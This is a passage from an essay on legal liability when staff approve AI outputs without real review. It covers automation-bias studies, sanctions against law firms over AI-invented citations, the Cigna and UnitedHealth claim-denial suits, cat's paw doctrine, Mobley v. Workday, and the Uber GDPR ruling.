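The mock-juror studies suggest that fear of blame can lead operators to follow an AI system because agreeing with it is easier to defend. Grayson Baird, who worked on those studies, told Penn State that the resulting caution leads to anxiety, extra tests and higher costs for patients.

Managers may reason in the same way. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compare decisions about running a business with decisions about what to report to outsiders. They suggest that managers who must answer to someone may give weight to an algorithm's advice because they expect that person to value it. Accountability can then lead to worse decisions, because the manager is trying to predict what that person wants as well as the right answer.

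Suppose the insurer's managers challenge half of the cases in which a reviewer wrongly overrules the system, but only 5% of wrongly approved denials are ever traced back to the reviewer. Suppose also that the penalty is the same for both mistakes. If p is the chance that the recommended denial is wrong, the reviewer's chance of being blamed is 5% × p for approving it and 50% × (1 − p) for overruling it. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will overrule the system only when p is above 91%.

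A reviewer who overrules a denial only when the chance that it is wrong is above 91% is far too cautious. If the care costs $4,000 and a wrong denial does $20,000 of harm, overruling is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 20%. Between 20% and 91%, the reviewer approves denials that should be overturned.

Doubling the penalty would leave the threshold for overruling at 91%, because the expected penalty for both approving and overruling would double. The reviewer might read the file more closely, but would still approve a denial that was 80% likely to be wrong. The employer could do more by examining approvals as often as overrulings. If it caught both kinds of mistake equally often, the threshold would fall to 50%.

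The operator in this example fears personal blame, which may come from a manager more than from a court. Employer liability could correct the imbalance, since an insurer that pays for wrongly approved denials has a reason to look for them. It could also worsen the imbalance if the insurer's lawyers think agreement with the AI system will look better at trial.

### How well do these results apply at work?

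Some evidence suggests that professionals resist bad advice better than the online participants in most of these experiments. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested working tutors and online participants on decisions about tutoring. When both groups saw only the AI's label, the over-reliance rate was 66% for tutors and 76% for online participants, so automation bias was still common among the tutors.

The findings on accountability are harder to extend to insurance reviewers than those on automation bias. Wrong advice has misled students, online workers, tutors and doctors, so it would probably mislead insurance reviewers too. The evidence that accountability helps comes mainly from students and online participants. The experiment with pilots found no clear benefit, which suggests that professionals may respond differently, but it is almost thirty years old and does not rule out a modest benefit.

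The threat of a lawsuit is in some ways weaker pressure than the experiments applied, although the possible loss is much larger. Marcoccia and colleagues charged people for every wrong answer, and Shaw and Nave told people immediately whether they were right. An insurance reviewer might approve thousands of denials before one leads to a lawsuit, and by then may have forgotten the file or left the company. An employer can make consequences follow much sooner by rechecking a few files each week and discussing them with the reviewer the next day.

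## Do written policies and training records protect an employer?

When staff miss an AI system's error, their employer can often produce a written policy telling them to check and records of their training. The suits against American health insurers have not gone far enough to show how much such documents help an employer in court. The closest decided cases concern lawyers who filed papers citing court decisions that an AI system had invented. In these cases the lawyer is the operator and the law firm is the employer.

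At least four of the firms had written rules on AI when their lawyers filed the false citations. Judges spared two of these firms a sanction (a penalty for misconduct in a case), partly because of those rules, and made the other two pay.

### When a firm answers for its lawyers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in a US federal court certifies that, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law. A lawyer who cites a nonexistent case without looking it up breaks this rule, even if the lawyer believed the case was real.

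Rule 11(c)(1) makes a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee, "absent exceptional circumstances". In 1989 the Supreme Court had held that judges could sanction only the individual who signed the paper, but the rule's drafters deliberately reversed that result in 1993. They reasoned that a firm should ordinarily share responsibility under established principles of agency, the body of law that includes respondeat superior. Careful training is therefore no defence unless it counts as an exceptional circumstance, a term the rule does not define.

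In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first widely reported case of this kind, a federal judge in New York applied the rule strictly and ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly. The firm had since improved its lawyers' access to a legal database and arranged training, but the judge wrote that it had not pointed to any exceptional circumstances. In 2025 a federal judge in Colorado similarly ordered a lawyer for the businessman Mike Lindell to pay $3,000 jointly with the lawyer's firm.

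Rule 11, however, does not cover motions about discovery, the stage at which the two sides obtain evidence from each other. And when a judge raises the problem without a request from the other side, some appeal courts require conduct "akin to contempt", which is worse than ordinary carelessness. Judges can fill these gaps with their inherent power to control their own courts, but they generally have to find bad faith or something equivalent first. A firm with a sensible policy is in a much better position under that test, because it is hard to accuse a firm of bad faith for something it told its lawyers not to do.

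### *Johnson v. Dunn*

The ruling that most favours written policies is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system against a suit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 the firm filed two discovery motions containing five false citations. Johnson's lawyers looked up the citations and told the judge, Anna Manasco, that they appeared to be made up.

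Three Butler Snow lawyers could have caught the errors. One partner asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two routine points and added them to the drafts without looking any of them up. The lawyer who wrote the drafts proofread these additions for grammar, then signed and filed the motions. The partner who led the practice group, whose name appeared on both motions, did not read the first and skimmed the second, concentrating on the facts and headings.

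Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look well researched but be "wholly inaccurate". Anyone using it for legal research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to check the results by traditional methods. The group leader in this case had never received a request for permission. Some of the firm's lawyers had also published articles on the dangers of AI in legal work.

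After the errors came to light, the firm spent heavily to look for more. Its own lawyers examined the citations in 40 cases, and it paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to review the same cases independently. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones.

In July 2025 Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. Manasco considered fines too weak because, if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Manasco did not sanction the firm. Rule 11 did not apply because the motions concerned discovery, so the test was bad faith. Manasco applied that test to the firm's "own conduct" and found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had responded well afterwards.

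Manasco's findings about supervision are in tension with that result. She found that the group leader had made no effort to verify the motions, had not asked anyone else to do so, and did not normally require it. The lawyer who filed them did not normally check citations that the two partners added, so nobody was likely to catch a false one. Manasco treated these failures as the personal misconduct of three people, but they also reflected how one of the firm's practice groups worked. The group leader was also the person whose permission the policy required. In a negligence claim against the firm, a plaintiff would argue that the group's routine was the firm's own carelessness.

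The policy that helped the firm also counted against the partner who had used ChatGPT. Manasco wrote that this partner had "blown through" all of the firm's internal controls, and cited the repeated warnings as a reason to find the conduct equivalent to bad faith. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which blaming an individual protects the organisation. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the partner could have found the problem within minutes by searching a database.

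Morgan Lewis's review is better evidence than the policy because it covers what the lawyers actually filed. It still does not show that anyone had been checking citations. The review found no other fabricated citations among 2,400, which could mean that the firm's lawyers were careful or that nobody else had taken citations from ChatGPT.

### *Jackson Hospital*

Four months later another firm, Gordon Rees, avoided sanctions in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Sanctions Against Cassie D. Preston* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025). Preston, a lawyer at the firm, represented a company that had supplied services for open-heart surgery to Jackson Hospital, which had since filed for bankruptcy. After the company lost its claim to some of the hospital's Medicare money, Preston filed a motion to reconsider that contained invented quotations and citations.

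At a hearing in August 2025, Judge Christopher Hawkins asked whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare the motion. Preston said no, and later admitted that this was false. Preston had not used it personally, but knew that someone who was not one of the firm's associates had. Less than 90 minutes before the hearing, after opposing lawyers had listed the problems, Preston had filed two more papers with further errors. One reused an invented quotation and attributed it to a different case.

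Gordon Rees had adopted an AI policy in June 2023 that required lawyers to get the IT department's approval before using an AI program and to verify its output before using it outside the firm. But the firm's chief legal officer told Hawkins that there was no specific record of Preston acknowledging the policy or its July 2025 update. Preston recalled reading the firm's handbook when joining but did not remember everything in it.

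The firm's management learned of the problem only when Hawkins ordered the firm to explain itself. The firm then paid the other side's full legal fees of $55,721.20 without disputing the amount. A partner searched about 2,700 of Preston's documents for court filings, checked their citations, and confirmed a problem in one other case, in Georgia. In September the firm adopted a rule that lawyers must check every citation in a court paper before filing it, or confirm that another lawyer on the case has done so.

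In its written defence, Gordon Rees (2025) accepted responsibility for Preston's conduct and explained at length why Manasco had released Butler Snow. Hawkins also released Gordon Rees, finding that it had taken "reasonable steps" both before and after the problem emerged. Hawkins quoted the bankruptcy version of Rule 11(c)(1), which makes firms jointly responsible in the same words, but did not name any exceptional circumstance. Preston received a public reprimand and lost permission to appear in that court.

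The one gap Hawkins saw in the firm's measures was the lack of proof that its staff knew the policies. Hawkins therefore required the firm to send the ruling and both policies to every lawyer within 30 days and obtain an acknowledgement from each. This may have made some lawyers read them, but Hawkins did not require the firm to sample its filings to check whether lawyers were following the new rule. The lack of signed acknowledgements had not caused the false citations either. Preston normally checked citations in a legal database but had not done so this time.

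The firm was soon in trouble again. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California found that several of a Gordon Rees lawyer's citations did not support the points made, and warned the lawyer against filing AI-invented ones. By February 2026, opposing lawyers in another case were accusing the same partner of inventing quotations and reversing what courts had held. They did not directly blame AI, and their accusation is not a finding. The filing behind the December warning may have predated the new rule. Two incidents at a large firm are weak evidence of how often its lawyers check citations, but they show why a judge might want to know how often lawyers check before giving a firm credit for a policy.

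### Two firms that paid

In the insurance dispute *Lacey v. State Farm*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed a retired judge as special master to handle discovery. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them how it was made. They worked it into the brief. About nine of the brief's 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

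The special master, Michael Wilner, could not confirm two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. They sent a new version the same day that removed the two incorrect citations but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle", ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 jointly and declined to sanction any individual. The client lost the chance to obtain the documents the brief had asked for.

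Both firms had agreed to cover the special master's fees for dealing with the errors, but K&L Gates argued separately that it should not be sanctioned. It said that it had strict policies on generative AI, that it blocked its lawyers from such tools until they were trained, and that none of its lawyers on the brief had access. Wilner did not discuss this argument in the order. The policy had little bearing on what went wrong, because it covered AI use by the firm's own lawyers and the false citations came from outside the firm. The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief had carefully checked the cases from their own research, but assumed that the other firm had checked the rest.

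The second case, *Jordan v. CHA* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), involved Goldberg Segalla, the firm that had dismissed a partner for using ChatGPT. A jury had awarded $24 million to the families of two children with brain damage from lead paint in their apartment, which the Chicago Housing Authority owned. In March 2025 the authority's lawyers at Goldberg Segalla asked the judge to overturn or reduce the award. Their motion relied partly on a nonexistent case, *Mack v. Anderson*, which they cited as a favourable decision on the most disputed question about evidence at the trial.

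Goldberg Segalla had banned AI use without approval since July 2023. Five days before filing the motion, it replaced the ban with a rule that lawyers must meticulously review AI output. The partner who used ChatGPT had written articles warning about unverified AI content, so a record of more training would have shown little that the articles did not. This partner expected several layers of review by colleagues, but the lead partner, who signed the motion, gave it a final read for typing errors and factual accuracy and did not look up the cases.

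The lead partner told the judge, Thomas Cushing, that because of the firm's AI ban, there had been no reason to suspect an invented case. If that is true, the ban made checking worse. A supervisor who believes that a policy has stopped staff from using AI may be less alert to its typical errors than one who knows they use it.

Cushing was more troubled by what happened after the families' lawyers exposed *Mack*. Over the next 58 days, apparently nobody at the firm read all the other cases cited in the motion. The lead partner then told the court three times that only one citation was false. The families' lawyers later identified 14 places where the motion misrepresented court decisions. In one, the motion said the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a reduction in damages, when that court had refused to order one.

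Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and the lead partner to pay $10,000. The total equaled 59.5 hours of work by the families' lawyer on the problem, at $1,000 an hour. The partner who had used ChatGPT paid nothing, because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signs. Illinois appeal courts disagree on whether the rule applies to firms, but Goldberg Segalla had accepted responsibility, so Cushing did not have to decide.

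### What separates the four cases

| Firm | Written rules beforehand | Response once the errors came to light | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Snow | Permission and full checks, from 2023 | Reviewed 40 cases and paid an outside firm to do the same | No sanction |
| Gordon Rees | Approval and verification, from 2023 | Repaid $55,721, reviewed the lawyer's other filings | No sanction, but had to collect acknowledgements |
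| K&L Gates | Strict policy, AI tools blocked without training | Its lawyers helped resubmit the brief with other errors left in | $31,100, jointly with Ellis George |
| Goldberg Segalla | Ban without approval from 2023, then a duty to review | Lead partner insisted that only one citation was false | $49,500 |

All four firms had a policy, so having one does not explain the different results. The two that escaped had also investigated thoroughly and told the court what they found, while lawyers at the other two corrected only the errors that someone else had pointed out. These cases cannot show whether a good response would have been enough without a policy.

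The outcomes also depended on whose response counted. Preston behaved worse than the lawyers in *Lacey*, repeating the errors after several warnings and lying to a judge. But Gordon Rees's managers were not involved until later, and Hawkins judged the firm by their response. Although *Lacey* and *Johnson* both depended on bad faith, Wilner treated the lawyers' conduct as their firms' conduct, much as respondeat superior would. Manasco asked whether the firm itself had behaved badly, which is closer to a claim for the firm's direct negligence. A policy helps a firm far more under Manasco's approach.

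Firms that avoided sanctions could still face large expenses. Gordon Rees paid more in legal fees than Goldberg Segalla paid as a penalty, and Butler Snow paid for a review that Manasco thought was "no doubt extremely expensive". The policies may have done more to protect these firms from a reprimand than to save them money.

In many other rulings, courts do not sanction the firm. In *Whiting*, for example, the court ordered the individual lawyers to pay more than $30,000 in legal fees and $15,000 each in punitive sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

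### How far do these cases apply to tort claims?

In both sanctions and employer liability cases, a judge has to decide whether a firm is responsible for an employee who trusted an AI system. The main difference is the level of fault required. An injured person suing in negligence has to prove only carelessness, and all three Butler Snow lawyers were plainly careless. If their carelessness had injured someone to whom they owed a duty of care, respondeat superior would have made the firm pay, whatever its policy said.

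Blaming the individual therefore has opposite effects in the two settings. In *Johnson*, the partner's breach of firm policy helped separate the firm from the misconduct. In the stroke patient's case, the reviewer's breach of a rule to read the whole file would help the patient's claim against the insurer. Policies and training records would help the insurer mainly against punitive damages or a claim that the insurer itself was careless.

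The two systems also have different purposes. Under Rule 11, a judge may impose only the sanction needed to deter a repetition, so a firm that has already reformed has a good argument for leniency. Tort law is also meant to compensate, and an excellent policy adopted after the injury does not compensate the stroke patient for a broken hip. By contrast, Manasco's order in *Johnson* gave no money to the plaintiff whose lawyers had found the false citations.

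A claim by the firm's own client would be a closer match. Because of the false citations, Cushing struck out the Chicago Housing Authority's whole argument that the $24 million award was excessive. If the authority could prove that this argument would probably have succeeded, it could sue Goldberg Segalla for malpractice. The firm would then be vicariously liable for its partners' negligence, and its 2023 ban on AI would be no defence.

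False citations are also unusually easy to catch. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look for them and a database to search, and the judge can confirm their findings in minutes. Most people harmed by a wrong insurance denial have no comparable way to check it. Law firms that rely on paperwork alone therefore have a fairly high chance of being caught, while an insurer that does the same may have a much lower one.

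### Harassment law and the value of a policy

American employment law has given employers credit for written policies for longer. In 1998, the Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer is vicariously liable when a supervisor sexually harasses an employee. But it allowed a defence if the supervisor took no formal action against the employee, such as dismissal or demotion. To use this defence, the employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaints procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

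Having a policy did not protect the employer in *Faragher* itself. The city had never distributed its harassment policy to its beach staff, who included the lifeguard Beth Ann Faragher, and the Supreme Court ruled that the city could not use the defence. An employer can meet that particular objection with signed acknowledgements, the remedy Hawkins chose for Gordon Rees.

The second half of the defence would be hard to apply to AI errors. An insurer might say that the stroke patient should have appealed against the denial. But the patient had to leave hospital almost at once and may not have known that software was involved, let alone that it had ignored the nurse's note.

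Under *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), an employer does not have to pay punitive damages for a manager's discriminatory decision if that decision went against the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law. The employee can still recover ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court worried that employers would otherwise have less reason to adopt anti-discrimination programmes, which is the usual argument for a compliance defence.

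In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see how judges treated such programmes. They looked for opinions in which a judge mentioned a policy or procedure, treated it as relevant, or deferred to it, meaning that the judge inferred fair treatment from the policy's existence without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little power and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that the judge could not observe directly.

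The quality of human oversight is also hard to observe, so judges may be tempted to infer it from policies in the same way. Edelman and colleagues' results are limited because the sample ends just after the Supreme Court created these defences and leaves out the many disputes that settle without an opinion. Deference also doesn't prove that a judge was wrong, since some of the policies may have worked well.

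### The case for giving policies some weight

An employer could fairly object that it cannot watch every member of staff. Goldberg Segalla has about 440 lawyers, and one of them ignored a clear rule. If courts gave no credit for rules, employers might put less effort into writing good ones, and courts would treat a firm that had warned its lawyers since 2023 no better than one that had never considered the problem.

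Written procedures can also change what people do. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals that introduced a surgical safety checklist, which had teams confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. The death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pressed for checklists and hospitals reported that staff almost always used them. There the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first study only compared hospitals before and after the change, so it may overstate the benefit. The eight hospitals may also have put more effort into making the checklist work, which no one could tell from the paperwork alone.

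Some policies are also better evidence of care than others. The Gordon Rees rule of September 2025 specifies who must do what before which event, and a later reader can compare the filed brief with the cases it cites. A general instruction to use AI responsibly is not specific and cannot be checked this way. A rule requiring the insurer's reviewer to record the date of the patient's last fall before approving a denial would deserve more weight than a rule to "exercise independent judgment".

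A written policy is also weaker evidence of proper checking when most firms have one. Suppose half of all firms check AI output properly, and 90% of those firms have a written policy. If only 20% of the other firms have one, a firm with a policy has an 82% chance of checking output properly. If 80% of the other firms have one, the chance is only 53%, barely above the 50% chance for a firm the court knows nothing about.

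Courts are making AI policies more common. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to share their firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In May a federal judge in Maine ordered another lawyer to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at their firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). These orders may well prevent some errors, but they also mean that judges in later cases will learn less from the fact that a firm has an AI policy.

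## What do courts do when human review existed only in form?

An employer that uses an AI system can usually name a person who approved each result, but that person may have approved it without examining it. Patients have alleged that this happened at several large American health insurers, and no court has yet decided whether it did. A Dutch appeal court decided a similar dispute in 2023, finding that Uber's human reviewers had added very little to its automated dismissals of drivers.

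### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is a system the insurer Cigna has used to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two do not match under Cigna's coverage rules, the claim goes to a doctor employed as a medical director, who can approve a denial. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, described the process from internal documents and interviews with former executives. One former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." PxDx is simpler than most AI systems, but a doctor's approval of a denial under it raises the same legal problem as a doctor's approval of an AI system's recommendation.

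Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that its doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the files. According to their complaint, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and stated that PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of covered claims. Cigna says doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It has a reasonable argument that some claims need little reading. If a policy covers a test only for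 certain conditions and the claim lists none of them, a doctor could correctly deny it within seconds.

Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not establish how long any doctor spent on a claim. The patients had brought three claims:

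- They sought the benefits that Cigna had refused to pay. Drozd dismissed this claim because they had not identified any terms in their plans that entitled them to those benefits.
- They alleged that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, which includes following the terms of the plans it administers. This claim survived for three of the six plaintiffs.
- They alleged unfair competition, based on a California statute that lets only licensed doctors or other competent health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. This claim survived for two plaintiffs.

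The court rejected the claim about the outcome but let both claims about the checking go forward. The patients may therefore be able to win by proving that no doctor really made the decision, without also proving that Cigna should have paid for their care.

According to the complaint, Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors had kept this promise by using PxDx. Drozd held that the plans could not reasonably mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added, on the California statute, that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

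A win might help future patients more than past ones. Drozd confirmed that the patients can use the fiduciary claim to seek an order changing how Cigna handles claims, but did not decide whether they can also use it to recover money. The stroke patient would still need a tort claim to get compensation for a broken hip.

The other three plaintiffs lost both claims because they could not show that PxDx had handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that these plaintiffs' files contained no such letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna routinely hid the system's role, but had no evidence to contradict the officer.

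By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing witnesses with *Snyder*, a similar class action in Connecticut. The two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a whole class of patients, with arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

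### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The suit against UnitedHealth is closer to the stroke patient's case, because it concerns a prediction of how much care someone needs after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

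The complaint alleges that about 90% of such denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The first figure is not the system's error rate, though many people have repeated it as such. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and 180 reversed. Those reversals would not show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, and patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer that loses nine in ten appeals has good reason to recheck a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

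This case depends more on what managers asked of their staff than on how many seconds staff spent on each file. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to the total for a group of patients with 1,000 projected days between them, staff could add only ten days, and could give one patient three extra weeks only by cutting other patients' stays. Even a conscientious reviewer with plenty of time would have had little freedom to correct the system.

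The surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the patients allege that it used AI instead. Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of their other state-law claims but not these two. As in the Cigna case, the patients can use a promise about who would decide to challenge weak human review without first proving negligence.

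UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and no court has ruled on that. The federal court in Minnesota has not yet decided whether the patients can sue as a class, and in May its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) extended the deadlines for evidence and class certification. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defence based on regulators' control of insurance premiums, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, faces a similar class action.

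### The cat's paw

When an AI system's recommendation is wrong or biased, an employer may argue that the person who approved it made an independent decision. American courts have dealt with the same argument about recommendations from people, in "cat's paw" cases. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them after the cat burns its paw. The monkey corresponds to a biased supervisor, and the cat to an unbiased manager who dismisses someone on the supervisor's word.

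The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist whose two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave Staub a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that Staub had broken its terms. Linda Buck, the vice president of human resources, had no such hostility. She relied on the report, read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that the first supervisor had invented the accusation behind the warning because of his military service, but Buck did not raise this with that supervisor.

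All eight Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for Staub. Under the majority's test, an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or similar penalty, and the act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of that penalty. The hospital argued that an independent investigation by the final decision-maker should always protect the employer from liability. The majority disagreed, because the supervisor's biased report can still be a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it.

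Suppose an AI system gives a nurse a low performance score and recommends dismissal. If a manager looks at the score and the personnel file and agrees, the score still helped cause the dismissal. If the manager instead discovers that the nurse has been stealing drugs and dismisses her or him for that alone, the score no longer matters. Under this reasoning, a review protects the employer only if the reviewer finds sufficient grounds independent of the score, which a reviewer who approves the recommendation in six seconds cannot do.

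*Staub* is hard to apply to AI because its rule requires a person's hostile motive and intent, though some cases will involve both. For example, a manager who dislikes reservists might configure the system to mark down anyone with long absences, knowing that human resources will follow its scores. The scores would then influence the decision in the same way as the false report about Staub, so the rule should apply.

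A system that learned its bias from old performance reviews is much harder to fit under *Staub*. The supervisors who wrote those reviews may have been biased against reservists, but neither they nor anyone else was trying to get this nurse dismissed years later. A court could treat the software as having a motive, but that would be a large step beyond *Staub*, and the objections to treating software as a wrongdoer would apply too. It also would not help with an ordinary mistake, because misreading a nurse's record is not discrimination.

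*Staub*'s reasoning about causation is easier to extend. The majority took it from ordinary tort law, under which an injury can have several causes. A later decision displaces an earlier cause only if it has an independent origin and nobody could have foreseen it. Suppose the stroke patient's insurer carelessly left nurses' notes out of its records and then blamed the reviewer's approval for the injury. The approval would be easy to foresee, and it would not be independent because it relied on the incomplete records. The patient would not need to prove intent, since the claim is for negligence.

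Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result in *Staub* but for a different reason. He would hold that when the official decision-maker merely rubber-stamps a recommendation, the employer has in fact delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation. He would also have protected employers that investigate reasonably, which would work much like a compliance defence.

### Workday and delegated screening

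Delegation is also central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Workday replied that it was a software vendor, not an employer or employment agency.

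In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case continue. Federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents, and Lin found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains. This theory avoids the objection that software cannot be an agent, because the alleged agent is Workday, a company. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group disproportionately without good reason. These claims require no proof of intent, so Mobley does not need the cat's paw theory.

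On this theory, a developer faces more legal risk when its customers check less. An employer that never opens the lowest-ranked applications has delegated the rejections to Workday, even if a recruiter formally approves them, while one that reads every application and treats Workday's score as one factor has delegated little. Delegating would not protect the employer, because it can be liable for its agent's discrimination as well as its own. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

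Lin has not decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its tools discriminate. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue their age claims together, treating the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In March 2026 she confirmed that federal law allows job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims over age, HR Dive reported.

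In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates the tools from California, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Her decision treats the screening as something Workday itself does, wherever the employer is. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday has since asked her to split up the group of about 15,000 people, which would leave each to sue separately. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

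### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

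Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve", even though the article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach in April 2023 to drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that specialists in a risk team in Kraków had investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court looked more closely at the specialists' work and concluded that their involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications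 and knowledge the specialists had, and they had not spoken to the drivers before Uber closed the accounts.

The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. In related judgments the same day, it rejected most of Uber's attempts to withhold information as trade secrets. Uber did not fully comply with the order about the dismissals, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court held that the company owed €584,000 in penalties.

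Speaking to the driver could improve the decision as well as the record of it. If the software flags an account because someone used it in two cities within an hour, the driver may be able to show that a phone was stolen. But a firm might meet both of the court's objections by using reviewers with good CVs and adding a short scripted phone call, without catching any more errors.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court extended Article 22 to some recommendations. The case, *SCHUFA*, concerned a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. As in *Staub*, the earlier recommendation still matters even though a human makes the later decision. But the rule suits software much better than the one in *Staub*, because the person affected does not have to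 prove that anyone intended harm.

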